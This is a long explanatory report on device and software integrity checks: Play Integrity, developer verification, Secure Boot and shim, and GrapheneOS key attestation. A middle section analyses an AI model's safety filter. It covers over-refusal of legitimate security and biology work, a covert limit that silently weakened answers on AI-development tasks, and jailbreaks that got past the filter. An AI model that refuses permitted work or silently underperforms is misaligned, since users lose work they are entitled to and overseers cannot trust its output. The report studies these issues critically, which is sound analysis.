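| Popular (over a million downloads) | 69,312 | 86.7% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Banking | 12,847 | 89.7% | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Cryptocurrency | 4,371 | 90.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Government | 814 | 87.2% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| Games | 20,000 | 95.0% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Random | 20,000 | 90.9% | 7.2% | 2.0% |

About nine in ten apps contained neither check, and even fewer than the remaining tenth had one that could still work, because Google had switched off SafetyNet three months before the download. MacDonald and Herwig infer that banking apps with only SafetyNet either never depended on it or let users through when it returned no result.

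These figures count apps, not the time people spend in them, and Play Integrity is more common in apps with many users. The categories are also rough. An app counted as banking if its technical name contained "bank", which leaves out financial apps with other names. It counted as government if its technical name started with "gov.", which probably leaves out most European government apps, because their names usually start with a country code. More than half of the government apps in the sample had not been updated for over two and a half years.

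The survey did not test apps on altered phones, so it can't show which ones refuse anyone. It would also miss an app that uses only hardware attestation or its own tamper protection. It predates the Volkswagen and ASN disputes and Mozilla's decision to add Play Integrity support to Firefox for Android, which *Firefox for Android adding Google Integrity checks* (Sneddon, 2026) reported in June 2026. Still, it gives a baseline for early 2025, when someone with an uncertified phone could expect most apps to work, with problems concentrated among popular ones.

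### Checks that arrive inside a library

App makers build much of an app from libraries, which are packages of code written by others. MacDonald and Herwig took apart the apps that showed traces of Play Integrity and found code to call it in 6,281 of them. They conclude that most of this use comes from third-party libraries.

Their counts support a slightly different statement. Of the 6,281 apps, 142 called Play Integrity only from the app maker's own code, 1,721 only from a library, and 4,418 from both. Libraries were therefore involved in about 98% of the apps, but were the only caller in 27%, where the app maker may never have decided to check anyone's phone.

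Google's own libraries account for most of the third-party use. Firebase Authentication, which handles logins, appeared in 3,880 apps, more than half of those the researchers took apart. Google's reCAPTCHA, which tries to tell people from bots, was also common. Such libraries often use Play Integrity to protect their provider's servers. The check affects an app's users only if they have to get through the library to do something important, such as logging in.

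A GrapheneOS user could then fail to log in to an app whose maker has no policy on GrapheneOS and doesn't know the check exists. If the user complained, the support team wouldn't be able to find the rule in the company's own code. MacDonald and Herwig did not measure how often this happens.

Defaults add to the problem. One Firebase service lets app makers set how much device integrity to require, and Google recommends the default values for most apps. A default isn't necessarily strict, but an app maker who accepts it without checking lets the library's author decide who can use the app. The simplest precaution is to test the finished app on an uncertified phone, since a search of the company's own code won't find a check inside a library.

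### Estimating the number of people refused

Google's forecasts give some idea of how many certified phones a stricter rule excludes. Before changing its levels in May 2025, Google estimated that on Android 13 and later, device results would fall by about 0.4% and strong results, which would start to require recent security updates, would fall by about 14.5%.

The change would therefore have removed about 14.5% of strong results, compared with 0.4% of device results. An app that required the strong level would have begun refusing roughly one in seven of the phones it used to accept, even though its developer had changed nothing. These figures are averages across apps, and they exclude everyone who was already failing before the change, including GrapheneOS users.

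Most of the 14.5% have ordinary, unaltered phones that the manufacturer no longer updates or that they have not updated themselves. The change also affected some company phones. Android Enterprise Community's *Google Play Integrity API behavioral changes* warned of an impact on devices that employers set up by QR code or similar methods. A designer who assumes that people who fail a check are hobbyists with altered phones will underestimate how many people fail and overestimate what they can do about it.

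An app maker can make a better estimate from its own records. If it logs the labels before enforcing them, it can count the accounts in each group and ask a sample of the account holders what they use. In a hypothetical app with two million users, a group of 0.5% is 10,000 people. If 100 of them are committing fraud, a rule that refuses the whole group blocks 99 honest customers for every fraudster.

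### Whether the check prevents fraud

The benefit is harder to establish. Google has suggested that apps using Play Integrity features see 80% less unauthorised usage, but MacDonald and Herwig cite this figure without testing it.

An 80% fall in unauthorised usage isn't the same as an 80% fall in fraud, because unauthorised use could include someone running a copied game or an altered app without stealing from anyone. If the measure counts altered copies as unauthorised, blocking them lowers the figure whether or not they did harm. The apps that adopt Play Integrity may also differ from other apps. MacDonald and Herwig found that most apps calling it also used other defences, which could account for part of the improvement. To separate the effects, Google or an app maker would have to enforce the check for a random share of users, then compare fraud losses and the number of honest users refused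 between that group and the rest.

Certified phones can pass the device level without recent updates on any version of Android. The strong level requires recent updates only on Android 13 and later, so an older phone that last received a security update in 2020 can pass it, while a newer phone 13 months behind fails. Google recommends that app makers using the strong level also check the Android version. It also publishes sample code for app makers who prefer the old definition, which doesn't require recent updates on newer phones.

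An app that requires the device level can therefore accept a phone with years of known, unpatched flaws and refuse one running GrapheneOS with this month's updates. GrapheneOS made the same complaint about Revolut. According to Keverenge, GrapheneOS also claims that Google designed the checks to keep competitors out rather than to protect users. The rules do keep competitors out, but they don't show that Google intended this, and they also protect users to some extent. The device level can detect some phones whose systems malware has taken over, and such phones are a real danger to their owners' bank accounts.

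Determined attackers have got round the check. Google moved to hardware evidence partly to make that harder, and now changes its verdicts when it detects compromised keys or excessive activity. The check can still be worthwhile if it makes large-scale fraud more expensive. But honest users may make up a growing share of the people who fail it, because criminals have a financial reason to keep looking for a way past it, while someone who only wants to lock their car will usually give up or buy another phone.

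### Identity checks on Android developers

Google is now adding a check on app developers. Google (2025) announced that developers would have to verify their identity and register their apps before people could install them in the ordinary way on certified Android phones. For full distribution, developers must prove who they are and show that they hold the private key that signs the app. Google says this is meant to make it harder for people who spread harmful apps to keep coming back under new names.

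The rollout has been slower than first planned:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Early access for invited developers |
| March 2026 | Verification opens to all developers |
| August 2026 | Google launches limited accounts and a route for experienced users |
| 30 September 2026 | The rule takes effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for participating stores |
| January 2027 | Worldwide rollout begins with seven distributors, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store |
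| Following months | The rule extends to every source of apps |

Google originally meant the September step to cover any app installed on a certified phone in the four countries. According to Google's *Android developer verification*, the version that took effect covers people who install from participating stores. After January, the rule reaches open-source catalogues and sideloading (installing an app from outside a store), and this stage matters most to independent developers.

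Google added two allowances after developers and users objected. Google says it heard from people who write apps for family or friends, and from experienced users willing to accept more risk. Students and hobbyists can open a limited account without a government document or a fee. They can then share an app with up to 50 authorised devices, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026). Some of Google's pages still give the original limit of 20.

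Experienced users can install unregistered apps through what Google calls the advanced flow, which involves several steps and a 24-hour wait (Simons, 2026, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). The delay makes sense as a defense against scammers who keep a victim on the phone and talk them through an installation, because it gives the victim a day to think or ask someone. Tinkerers must wait a day too, but they don't have to identify themselves or ask permission. The route also works for apps whose developers want to remain anonymous.

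The advanced flow lets people install unregistered apps after a day's wait, so Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, is wrong to tell visitors that Google will block every such app worldwide with "no opt-out". The campaign has a better argument about distribution, and quotes F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, as calling the rule an "existential threat". Even if an app isn't banned, the wait will probably lose it most casual users.

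Google says that registration takes less than ten minutes and that registered apps already make up over 99% of installs. But that percentage mostly reflects large apps. Small tools for research or privacy often have about 300 users each, which hardly affects it. A pseudonymous researcher with 300 users is well over the limit of 50 devices, so they must either give Google a government document or send their users through the advanced flow.

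The rule applies only to certified phones, so GrapheneOS users should still be able to install unregistered apps without the wait. But their phones fail Play Integrity's device level, so someone who needs both unregistered apps and a bank that requires certification may have to accept the delay or carry two phones.

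## Estimating how much legitimate research an automatic filter blocks

Judging a safety classifier on an AI model requires an estimate of the share of legitimate researchers' requests it blocks. An app maker can count the phones a device check turns away, but a classifier refuses individual requests, so a researcher may get ten answers and be refused the eleventh, which could be the one the project depended on. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a well-documented case, although the figure people usually quote for it doesn't measure this share.

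### How the filter treats an unverified user

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a cybersecurity filter with two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model. The filter then decides whether to block the conversation based on both results. Anthropic trained the filter on harmful exchanges and gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out by itself, since these make large-scale abuse possible.

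As Anthropic describes them, neither stage uses information about who is asking, so a defender gets the same result as an intruder unless one of them has joined an access programme.

In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice naming the model that answered. Developers who connect their own programs get a refusal with a reason, unless they have switched on the same fallback. How much a researcher loses depends on the work. In Anthropic's tests, the unfiltered version of Fable 5 reproduced known vulnerabilities in 83.8% of tasks, and Opus 4.8 did so in 78.1%. The success rates for turning Firefox crashes into working exploits were 88.4% and 8.8%.

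### Requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose

After Fable 5 returned from its export-control suspension in July, Anthropic published the categories its cybersecurity filter is supposed to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, red-teaming, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
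| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, incident response | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

An estimate of lost research has to include the legitimate work a filter is meant to block, as well as false positives, which are requests it blocks but should have allowed. For example, a red-teamer who attacks a client's network with permission does legitimate work, but Anthropic's rules put that work in the high-risk category. The filter is meant to block it, so a false-positive rate would leave it out.

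Anthropic also blocks many requests that it considers probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so the filter is less likely to miss a harmful one. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks work only slightly, so with a wide margin they tend to unlock something harmless. Anthropic says the bypass that led to the export controls was one of these.

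The remaining reason was that Anthropic could release the model sooner with an over-broad filter than with a precise one, and it wanted people to have the model's other abilities. The filter made attacks harder. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short offensive tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. But the UK's AI Security Institute still found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours, and about two days later could sometimes obtain several steps of a malicious task.

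Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models, argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that without the filter the public would have had Opus all the time, so getting Opus in 5% of sessions is an improvement. This is a good argument for the average user, but it is much weaker for a researcher whose subject almost always triggers the filter, because that researcher still gets Opus nearly all the time.

### The complaints, and the origin of the 5% figure

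Security researchers began reporting blocks on defensive work within days. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine incident response, detection and basic forensic tasks to Opus 4.8. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported complaints from two other researchers, one about reading a blog post and one about writing secure code. *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears* (Mitchell, 2026) includes an account from Varin Khera of the security company SECStrike.ai, who said that ordinary terms such as "CVEs", the catalogue entries for known vulnerabilities, often triggered the fallback.

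These are individual reports, and people who had no trouble had little reason to write in. But Anthropic's own testing also suggests that the filter blocks legitimate work. On Terminal-Bench, a set of realistic coding tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. The unfiltered model scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, so the filter removed about 70% of the new model's lead over Opus 4.8.

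The filter that Anthropic added to block Amazon's technique probably also stops more of programmers' harmless coding requests. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic's redeployment announcement includes no figure for the additional harmless requests it stops, which researchers would need.

Khera said Anthropic had reported a false-positive rate of roughly 5%. The number seems to come from Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which says the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026) pointed out that this counts every fallback, including those that stopped real misuse. It is an upper limit on total disruption across all users.

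The system card reports very few wrongful refusals. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless prompts through the developer interface and 0.49% in Anthropic's app. But those prompts covered sensitive subjects across 16 policy areas, so the results are weak evidence of how often the model refuses legitimate requests in everyday security work. The test also counted a prompt as refused only if the model declined to engage with it, so it probably counted a question as a success if Opus 4.8 answered it after a fallback.

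These figures are all consistent with Lee and Khera. If security researchers account for 2% of sessions, the filter could interrupt all of theirs and still interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions overall.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports a small outside test in which the filter blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions (36%) put to the model. That rate mostly reflects which subjects the testers chose, because the filter blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

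With only 15 questions per subject, zero blocks is compatible with a true block rate of up to about 20%. Exam questions about computer security are also much milder than the work itself. Most of the biology blocks were probably policy rather than a misfire, as the write-up calls them, since Anthropic had announced that it would send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 for the time being.

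### Working out the rate for researchers

A filter can look accurate and still block a great deal of research. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 security requests are harmful, and that the filter blocks 99% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest.

| | Requests | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 4,995 | 94,905 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,094 | 94,906 |

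Only 99 of the 5,094 blocked requests are harmful, or about 2%. In general, if *h* is the harmful share of requests, *c* the share of harmful requests the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests it blocks, then the harmful share of everything it blocks is

*hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

The harmful share of blocks is low because harmful requests are rare. Catching every harmful request would add only one to the 99 already blocked. Cutting *f* from 5% to 2% would more than double the harmful share, but only to about 5%.

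Blocking about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one may still be reasonable if the harmful request could help shut down a hospital and the harmless users get a slightly weaker answer. Those users lose more if they get no answer, or if the weaker model cannot do the job.

If researchers send 2,000 of the harmless requests, about 2%, and the filter blocks half of them, they receive 1,000 of the 4,995 wrongful blocks, or about 20%. The other 3,995 blocks fall on 97,900 requests from everyone else, a rate of about 4.1%. The overall rate is still 5%.

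Long tasks widen the gap between the block rate per request and the block rate per session. If the filter blocked 5% of harmless requests at random, a session of 20 requests would have a 64% chance of at least one block. Real blocks cluster by subject, so the true figure would differ, but if a company publishes only one of the two rates, readers can easily misjudge how often the filter interrupts legitimate work.

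To find the researchers' rate, the company needs a sample of their requests and a judgment about which were legitimate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor released in September, reports a partial measurement of this kind. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models and had an AI model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of those sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than the filter on Opus 5, another Anthropic model. The sample leaves out red-teamers' authorised attacks, because they are not purely defensive. It could also miss researchers who had already moved to another company's model.

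Anthropic had meanwhile narrowed its biology filter, as its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes. Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. A 60% reduction would lower the hypothetical researchers' rate from 50% to 20%.

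Fable 5.1 also lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, which should help open-source auditors. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs because Anthropic considers that technique more common among attackers. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did. Anthropic could therefore have avoided at least some of the blocking in June without an obvious loss of security, although it may have needed the three months to learn how.

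### The hidden limit on AI research

The system card of 9 June disclosed another restriction, which Anthropic designed to go unnoticed by users. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, preserved the original wording. When the system detected a request aimed at frontier model development, such as building training infrastructure or designing chips for a large model, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic's methods included modifying the prompt, fine-tuning a small part of the model, and using steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction.

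Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This is another average that doesn't show the rate for the group most affected. If those organisations made up 0.1% of customers and each sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would weaken about 30% of their requests. AI laboratories probably send far more than average, which would lower the rate, but they can still learn very little from the 0.03% figure about their own chances of being affected.

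Anthropic imposed the restriction to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also stop people willing to ignore the terms. Anthropic hid the limit to save time. In a statement that Willison reposted, the company said that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because users can probe it, whereas it could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

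Protests began within hours of the launch. A day after it, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limit visible, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Flagged requests now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged cybersecurity requests do. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the new filter, so some of the people who had asked for a visible limit might have more legitimate requests flagged.

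Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to a research tool "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, suggested the policy would hold back AI research on cancer. Anthropic had described a much narrower scope, but outsiders had no good way to check what the hidden limit covered.

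Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the research it was denying to others, so the frontier would still advance, but with more of the power in one company. Making the restriction visible does not address this objection, and Willison too would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction. Anthropic can reply that it trusts its own safeguards more than other developers', but it competes with them, so it is a poor judge of the question. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic has legitimate reasons for the restriction but calls hiding it a serious mistake.

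*Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, raises a wider problem. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude says the model should make clear when it is not helping to the best of its ability, but the hidden limit made the deployed system do the opposite. A company could use the same method to change answers for one political party, or one person, without retraining the model or telling anybody. Forethought wants companies to promise not to make undisclosed changes of this kind, and to apply their published standards to the whole system users deal with.

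### How a hidden limit spoils an experiment

Researchers can count refusals when a model refuses openly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and ranked second. When the testers counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped to 94th. They could calculate this second score only because they could see the refusals. The safeguards certainly made direct measurement of the model harder, but the article goes further and concludes that they made it impossible.

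An answer affected by a hidden limit looks like any other. Suppose a safety researcher wants to know whether Fable 5 sandbags (deliberately performs below its ability) when asked for help with AI development. The researcher gives it 100 tasks on training infrastructure and 100 equally difficult tasks on web software. It solves 60 of the first set and 80 of the second.

With an open fallback, the researcher can see in the log which answers came from Opus 4.8 and set them aside. With a hidden limit, the difference of 20 tasks has at least three possible causes: the model may be worse at training code, it may be sandbagging, or the company may have weakened it. Running more tasks would measure the difference more precisely but would not reveal its cause, because the limit would affect the same kind of task every time. The web tasks would not work as a control because the limit never applies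 to them.

During development, early prototypes of Anthropic's hidden limit caused repeated reasoning failures in the model. Someone testing the model without knowing about the prototypes would probably have reported these failures as a defect in the model. The system card's disclosure would not have solved this problem for users of the released version, because it warned that some answers might be weaker without identifying which ones.

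Open fallbacks can also contaminate an experiment if the researcher does not record them. A program that automatically accepts Opus 4.8's answers should record which model produced each answer. In the exam-question test, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also returned a block as an error. According to the test's write-up, a single such error can halt a larger automated run.

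## Accepting other signers: Secure Boot and alternative phone systems

A service can keep its check and let more people through by accepting signatures from more than one source. Secure Boot, which has the longest record with this kind of exception, lets the owners of most PCs add their own key or turn the check off. GrapheneOS is now asking banks and other services to make a similar exception for phones.

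### The keys inside a PC

Secure Boot is part of UEFI, a standard for firmware, the built-in code that runs before the operating system. It is meant to stop bootkits, malicious programs that replace the bootloader. A bootkit runs before the operating system, so it can alter the system as it loads and then show antivirus software a clean copy of the file it replaced.

Edge (2012), in *LSS*, an account of a talk by the Linux developer Matthew Garrett, describes four stores of keys in the firmware:

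| Store | What it holds | Who normally controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key | The key that authorises changes to the key exchange keys | The computer's manufacturer |
| Key exchange keys | Keys that authorise changes to the two lists below | Microsoft, with the manufacturer above it |
| Allowed list (db) | Keys and file fingerprints that the firmware accepts | Holders of a key exchange key |
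| Forbidden list (dbx) | Keys and file fingerprints that the firmware always rejects | Holders of a key exchange key |

The firmware starts a bootloader only if the allowed list covers it and the forbidden list does not. The platform key ranks above Microsoft's key so that a manufacturer could replace Microsoft's key if Microsoft lost control of it. An owner who can install a platform key therefore controls everything below it.

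### The dispute over Windows 8

In September 2011 Garrett, then at the Linux company Red Hat, warned on his blog mjg59 that a PC with only Microsoft's and the manufacturer's keys would not start an ordinary copy of Linux. Microsoft was going to require Secure Boot on every PC with a Windows 8 logo, and manufacturers earned so little on each laptop that they could hardly refuse the marketing money that came with the logo.

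Signing Linux would have been difficult. Linux developers would have had to persuade every manufacturer to include their key. People who compile their own kernel, the core of the operating system, would have had no signature for it. And the licence of GRUB 2, a common Linux bootloader, seemed to require anyone who distributed a signed copy to publish the signing key, which would have made the signature worthless.

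Microsoft replied that month in Mangefeste's *Protecting the pre-OS environment with UEFI*, which said that "the customer is in control of their PC" and showed a Samsung tablet with a firmware option to turn Secure Boot off. But Microsoft let manufacturers decide whether to offer that option. Garrett expected many to provide only the minimum their market required, and OSNews' *Microsoft Responds to Secure Boot* reported that hardware companies had confirmed to Red Hat that some machines would not have the option. In October the Free Software Foundation began a campaign against what it called "restricted boot", according to LinuxDevices' *Free Software Foundation* (2011).

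By January 2012 Microsoft had made the option mandatory for ordinary PCs, which use x86 processors. Microsoft's *Secure Boot* lists the conditions. Microsoft prohibited the option on devices with ARM processors, the type used in phones and many tablets.

| | x86 PCs certified for Windows 8 | ARM devices certified for Windows 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Boot when sold | On | On |
| Off switch for the owner | Compulsory | Forbidden |
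| Owner can add keys | Compulsory | Forbidden |
| Ways to install Linux | Switch the check off, add a key, or use a loader that Microsoft has signed | Use a system signed with a key already in the device, or exploit a security flaw |

Under the PC rule, as quoted in Redmond Channel Partner (2012), a "physically present user" had to be able to disable Secure Boot, but no program could. This was a sensible safeguard because malware that arrives over the internet can't press a key during start-up. The rule therefore separates most attackers from most owners without anyone having to give a name or a reason. It doesn't stop a thief or an abusive partner who has the machine. It is also awkward for an organisation with thousands of computers, which would have to send someone to each one to disable Secure Boot. Garrett expected that large buyers could get manufacturers to deliver machines with no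 keys or with the buyer's own.

Having to turn Secure Boot off still deterred some people. A commenter on Garrett's blog pointed out that newcomers often try Linux from a disc or USB stick before installing it, and that a warning not to disable a security feature would scare many of them away. Microsoft's help page, *Secure Boot Overview*, says that only the manufacturer can edit the key database, although the certification rules required PCs to let the owner add to it. An owner who relied on the page would miss this better option and conclude that the only choice was to turn Secure Boot off.

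Writing for the Software Freedom Law Center, Williamson (2012) argued in *Microsoft confirms UEFI fears, locks down ARM devices* that the ARM rule had nothing to do with security. If letting owners add keys were dangerous, Microsoft would not have required PCs to allow it. He suggested the reasons were commercial. Microsoft had no older versions of Windows to support on ARM, and its share of the mobile market was too small to worry competition authorities.

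His argument about security is strong, since the same bootkits threaten both kinds of machine. His account of the motive is less certain, and Microsoft declined to comment on its ARM requirements at the time. The immediate harm was probably small, because hardly anyone owned a Windows device with an ARM processor. Garrett said in September 2012 that this market "doesn't exist". But those who did buy one could not add a key, even if they had the technical skill.

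Microsoft later weakened the PC rule too. Under the Windows 10 terms presented in 2015, manufacturers could choose whether to let owners turn Secure Boot off, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's Windows 10 secure boot ruling spells trouble for Linux lovers, dual-booters*. In 2022 some new Lenovo ThinkPads did not trust the Microsoft key that signs Linux loaders until the owner changed a firmware setting, so Linux users had to know that the setting existed. OMG! Linux's *Phew, You CAN Use Secure Boot Linux on New Lenovo ThinkPads* quotes Lenovo as saying that Microsoft required this default.

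### How shim gets Linux past the check

Linux developers wanted people to be able to install their systems without opening the firmware menu. This required a signature that PCs already accepted, which in practice meant Microsoft's. Garrett estimated that an independent Linux signing authority would cost "at least millions" and take more than a year to set up, and nobody volunteered to do it.

In 2012, getting Microsoft's signature meant opening an account with the certificate company Verisign, paying a fee and uploading the file. A signed copy came back a day later. Linux distributions, the packaged versions of Linux such as Red Hat's, change too often to repeat this for every update, so they submit only a small loader called shim that seldom changes. It works like this:

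1. The firmware recognises Microsoft's signature and starts shim.
2. Shim contains the distribution's own key and uses it to check the full bootloader. As LWN, a Linux news site, explains, the distribution's key can then serve as the root of trust for the programs that follow.
3. The distribution signs its kernel and drivers with that key, without going back to Microsoft.
4. The owner can add another key. Shim asks for confirmation at the keyboard during start-up and stores the key where the running operating system can't change it.

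The last step lets users compile a kernel, sign it and start it with Secure Boot still on. It also helped solve the licence problem, because the Free Software Foundation concluded, after discussions with Garrett and others, that distributions could keep their signing keys secret as long as users could install their own keys.

Garrett helped small distributions in late 2012 by releasing a signed shim for general use. TrueSatan wrote in *Matthew Garrett Makes Available Secure Bootloader For Linux Distros* that it worked without the distribution having to get a key from Microsoft. A distribution that wants its own shim now goes through a public review. Volunteers, mostly from other distributions, read the applicant's changes, ask how it protects its signing key, and try to rebuild the submitted file from its source code. These reviewers do much of the judging, but Microsoft holds the key that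 signs the shim and can still refuse after they approve it.

Microsoft also influences what a signed Linux system may do. Garrett expected Microsoft to put a Linux bootloader on the forbidden list if attackers could use the signed kernel to launch an altered copy of Windows. Linux developers therefore planned to restrict several functions under Secure Boot. These included starting a new kernel without restarting the computer, and hibernation, which an attacker could exploit by planting a false memory image on the disk. Readers of Edge's article, including one who regularly used hibernation, complained about losing useful functions to satisfy Microsoft. The restrictions have a security purpose, since a signature offers little protection if the signed program will run anything, but they take functions away from Linux users to reduce a risk that falls mainly on Windows users.

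### Revocation and expiry

In August 2024 a Windows security update blocked old Linux bootloaders with known flaws. Microsoft meant the update to skip computers that had both Windows and Linux installed, but it failed to recognise some of them, and Linux stopped starting on those machines. The bootloaders did need replacing, but Microsoft, which made neither the bootloaders nor the computers, had disabled people's operating systems by mistake. Owners could get Linux back by switching Secure Boot off, removing the new block and switching Secure Boot back on. Owners of locked ARM devices could not have done this, because they can't switch Secure Boot off.

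The certificate expiry of 2026 went much better. Two Microsoft certificates from 2011 expired that June, the one for key exchange on 24 June and the one for signing Linux shims on 27 June (AlmaLinux, 2026). LWN had given an earlier expiry date for the shim key, 11 September 2025, and warned that installation discs with an old shim would stop working after it. Red Hat disagreed, saying that an old shim would keep working, even for new installations, wherever the firmware still trusted the 2011 certificate. In July 2026, AlmaLinux, a Linux distribution, reported that existing systems were starting exactly as before.

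Once a certificate expires, Microsoft can't use it to sign anything new, but firmware still accepts files Microsoft signed with it earlier. Revoking the certificate makes firmware reject those files. Hardware manufacturers had good reason not to revoke the 2011 certificate, because Microsoft had also used it to sign start-up code on devices such as graphics cards.

It also helped that Microsoft began signing shims with both its 2011 and 2023 keys in October 2025, about eight months before the deadline. Red Hat's *Secure Boot Certificate Changes in 2026* says that the company released a shim with both signatures on 10 June, and that this shim starts on any machine that trusts either certificate. But later shims can have only the 2023 signature, so a PC whose firmware trusts only the 2011 certificate will reject them until someone updates its keys. Such PCs tend to be older, and people often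 install Linux on a computer because its manufacturer no longer supports it.

### Games that require Secure Boot

A commenter on Garrett's 2011 post predicted that new games would require Secure Boot to stop cheating, and some now do. Riot Games requires it for *Valorant* on Windows 11, and Electronic Arts requires it for *Battlefield 6*. The reason is much the same as for bootkits, because a cheat that loads before the game's protection can hide from it. PC owners can still turn Secure Boot off, but they must have it on to play these games. Someone who turned it off to run an unsigned operating system has to turn it on again each time they play, or give up either the game or that system.

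Shim works better here than turning Secure Boot off, because a player who also uses a signed Linux distribution can leave Secure Boot on all the time. An owner's added key may work too, if the game checks only whether Secure Boot is on. But Secure Boot by itself doesn't prove anything to an outsider, and Edge points out that a program can't trust what the firmware reports unless it can trust all the code underneath. A game company that wants better evidence needs attestation, and its server could then reject a computer because of a key the owner added.

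### GrapheneOS's published keys

Attestation puts GrapheneOS users in this position already. They can lock the bootloader again after installation, but a bank's server still has to recognise GrapheneOS's key. GrapheneOS therefore asks services to accept its keys through the attestation built into Android, and describes the procedure in some detail:

1. The app requests the usual hardware-signed record of the phone's state, which also identifies the app.
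2. The bank's server checks the chain of certificates as in any attestation. It must also make sure that only the certificate directly above the app's key comes with such a record, because an attacker could otherwise extend the chain and add a false one.
3. If the phone reports "Verified", it is running its manufacturer's system. If it reports "SelfSigned", it has checked its system against a key that somebody installed later.
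4. For a self-signed system, the server compares the key's fingerprint with the ones GrapheneOS publishes, and accepts the phone if it finds a match.

A bank can keep using Play Integrity and accept any phone that passes either that check or hardware attestation, which also accommodates older phones whose hardware attestation is faulty. It has to keep its list of key fingerprints current, because GrapheneOS uses a separate key for each phone model and an outdated list will reject customers with newer models. In May 2026 the list had 21 fingerprints, all for Google's Pixel devices. GrapheneOS publishes the list as a signed file with a timestamp, so a bank's server could fetch updates automatically and refuse an older copy.

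Google keeps an important role, much as Microsoft does with shim. The phone's certificates normally lead back to Google's root key, and Google maintains the list of revoked ones. But Google no longer decides which operating systems the bank accepts. GrapheneOS says Android also supports other roots of trust, which could eventually allow hardware that Google hasn't certified.

The Swiss online bank Swissquote has adopted the method. A GrapheneOS statement, reposted as *Swissquote has launched official support for GrapheneOS for their main app*, says the bank first supported GrapheneOS in its Yuh finance app, tested the change in its main app in 2025, and later made that support official. The statement adds that Swissquote could easily extend the server code to other systems. Including Hyundai and Kia, which GrapheneOS says did the same for their car apps, there are only a handful of named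 adopters. Swissquote's adoption shows that a regulated bank can accept an uncertified system, but the bank has published nothing on how fraud among customers using GrapheneOS compares with fraud among its other customers.

Many apps need no special arrangement. GrapheneOS now tells users when an app calls Play Integrity and lets them block the call, because some apps work without it (Rudra, 2026, *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives*). GrapheneOS doesn't try to fake certification, because the workaround would break often and need constant repair.

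The proposal helps fewer people than the PC rule did. It covers people who run an official GrapheneOS release, but not those who modify the code and sign their own version, because their key's fingerprint won't be on the list. It also excludes auditors who rebuild the system from source to check whether it matches the published code. Banks could partly accommodate these users through pinning, a method in GrapheneOS's guide that pairs a service with one particular phone. A bank might check a customer's identity in person, register their self-signed phone, and then accept only that phone running that system. The bank would still know nothing about the system's quality, so it might reasonably limit payment sizes.

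### Disputes over who keeps the list

Four European companies want to spare each bank the work of keeping its own list. Volla, Murena, Iodé and Apostrophy make phones or Android-based systems without Google's services, and Heise's *Paying without Google* describes their joint project, UnifiedAttestation. It has three parts:

- a service in the operating system, which apps can call with a few lines of code
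- a decentralised service that verifies the system's certificate
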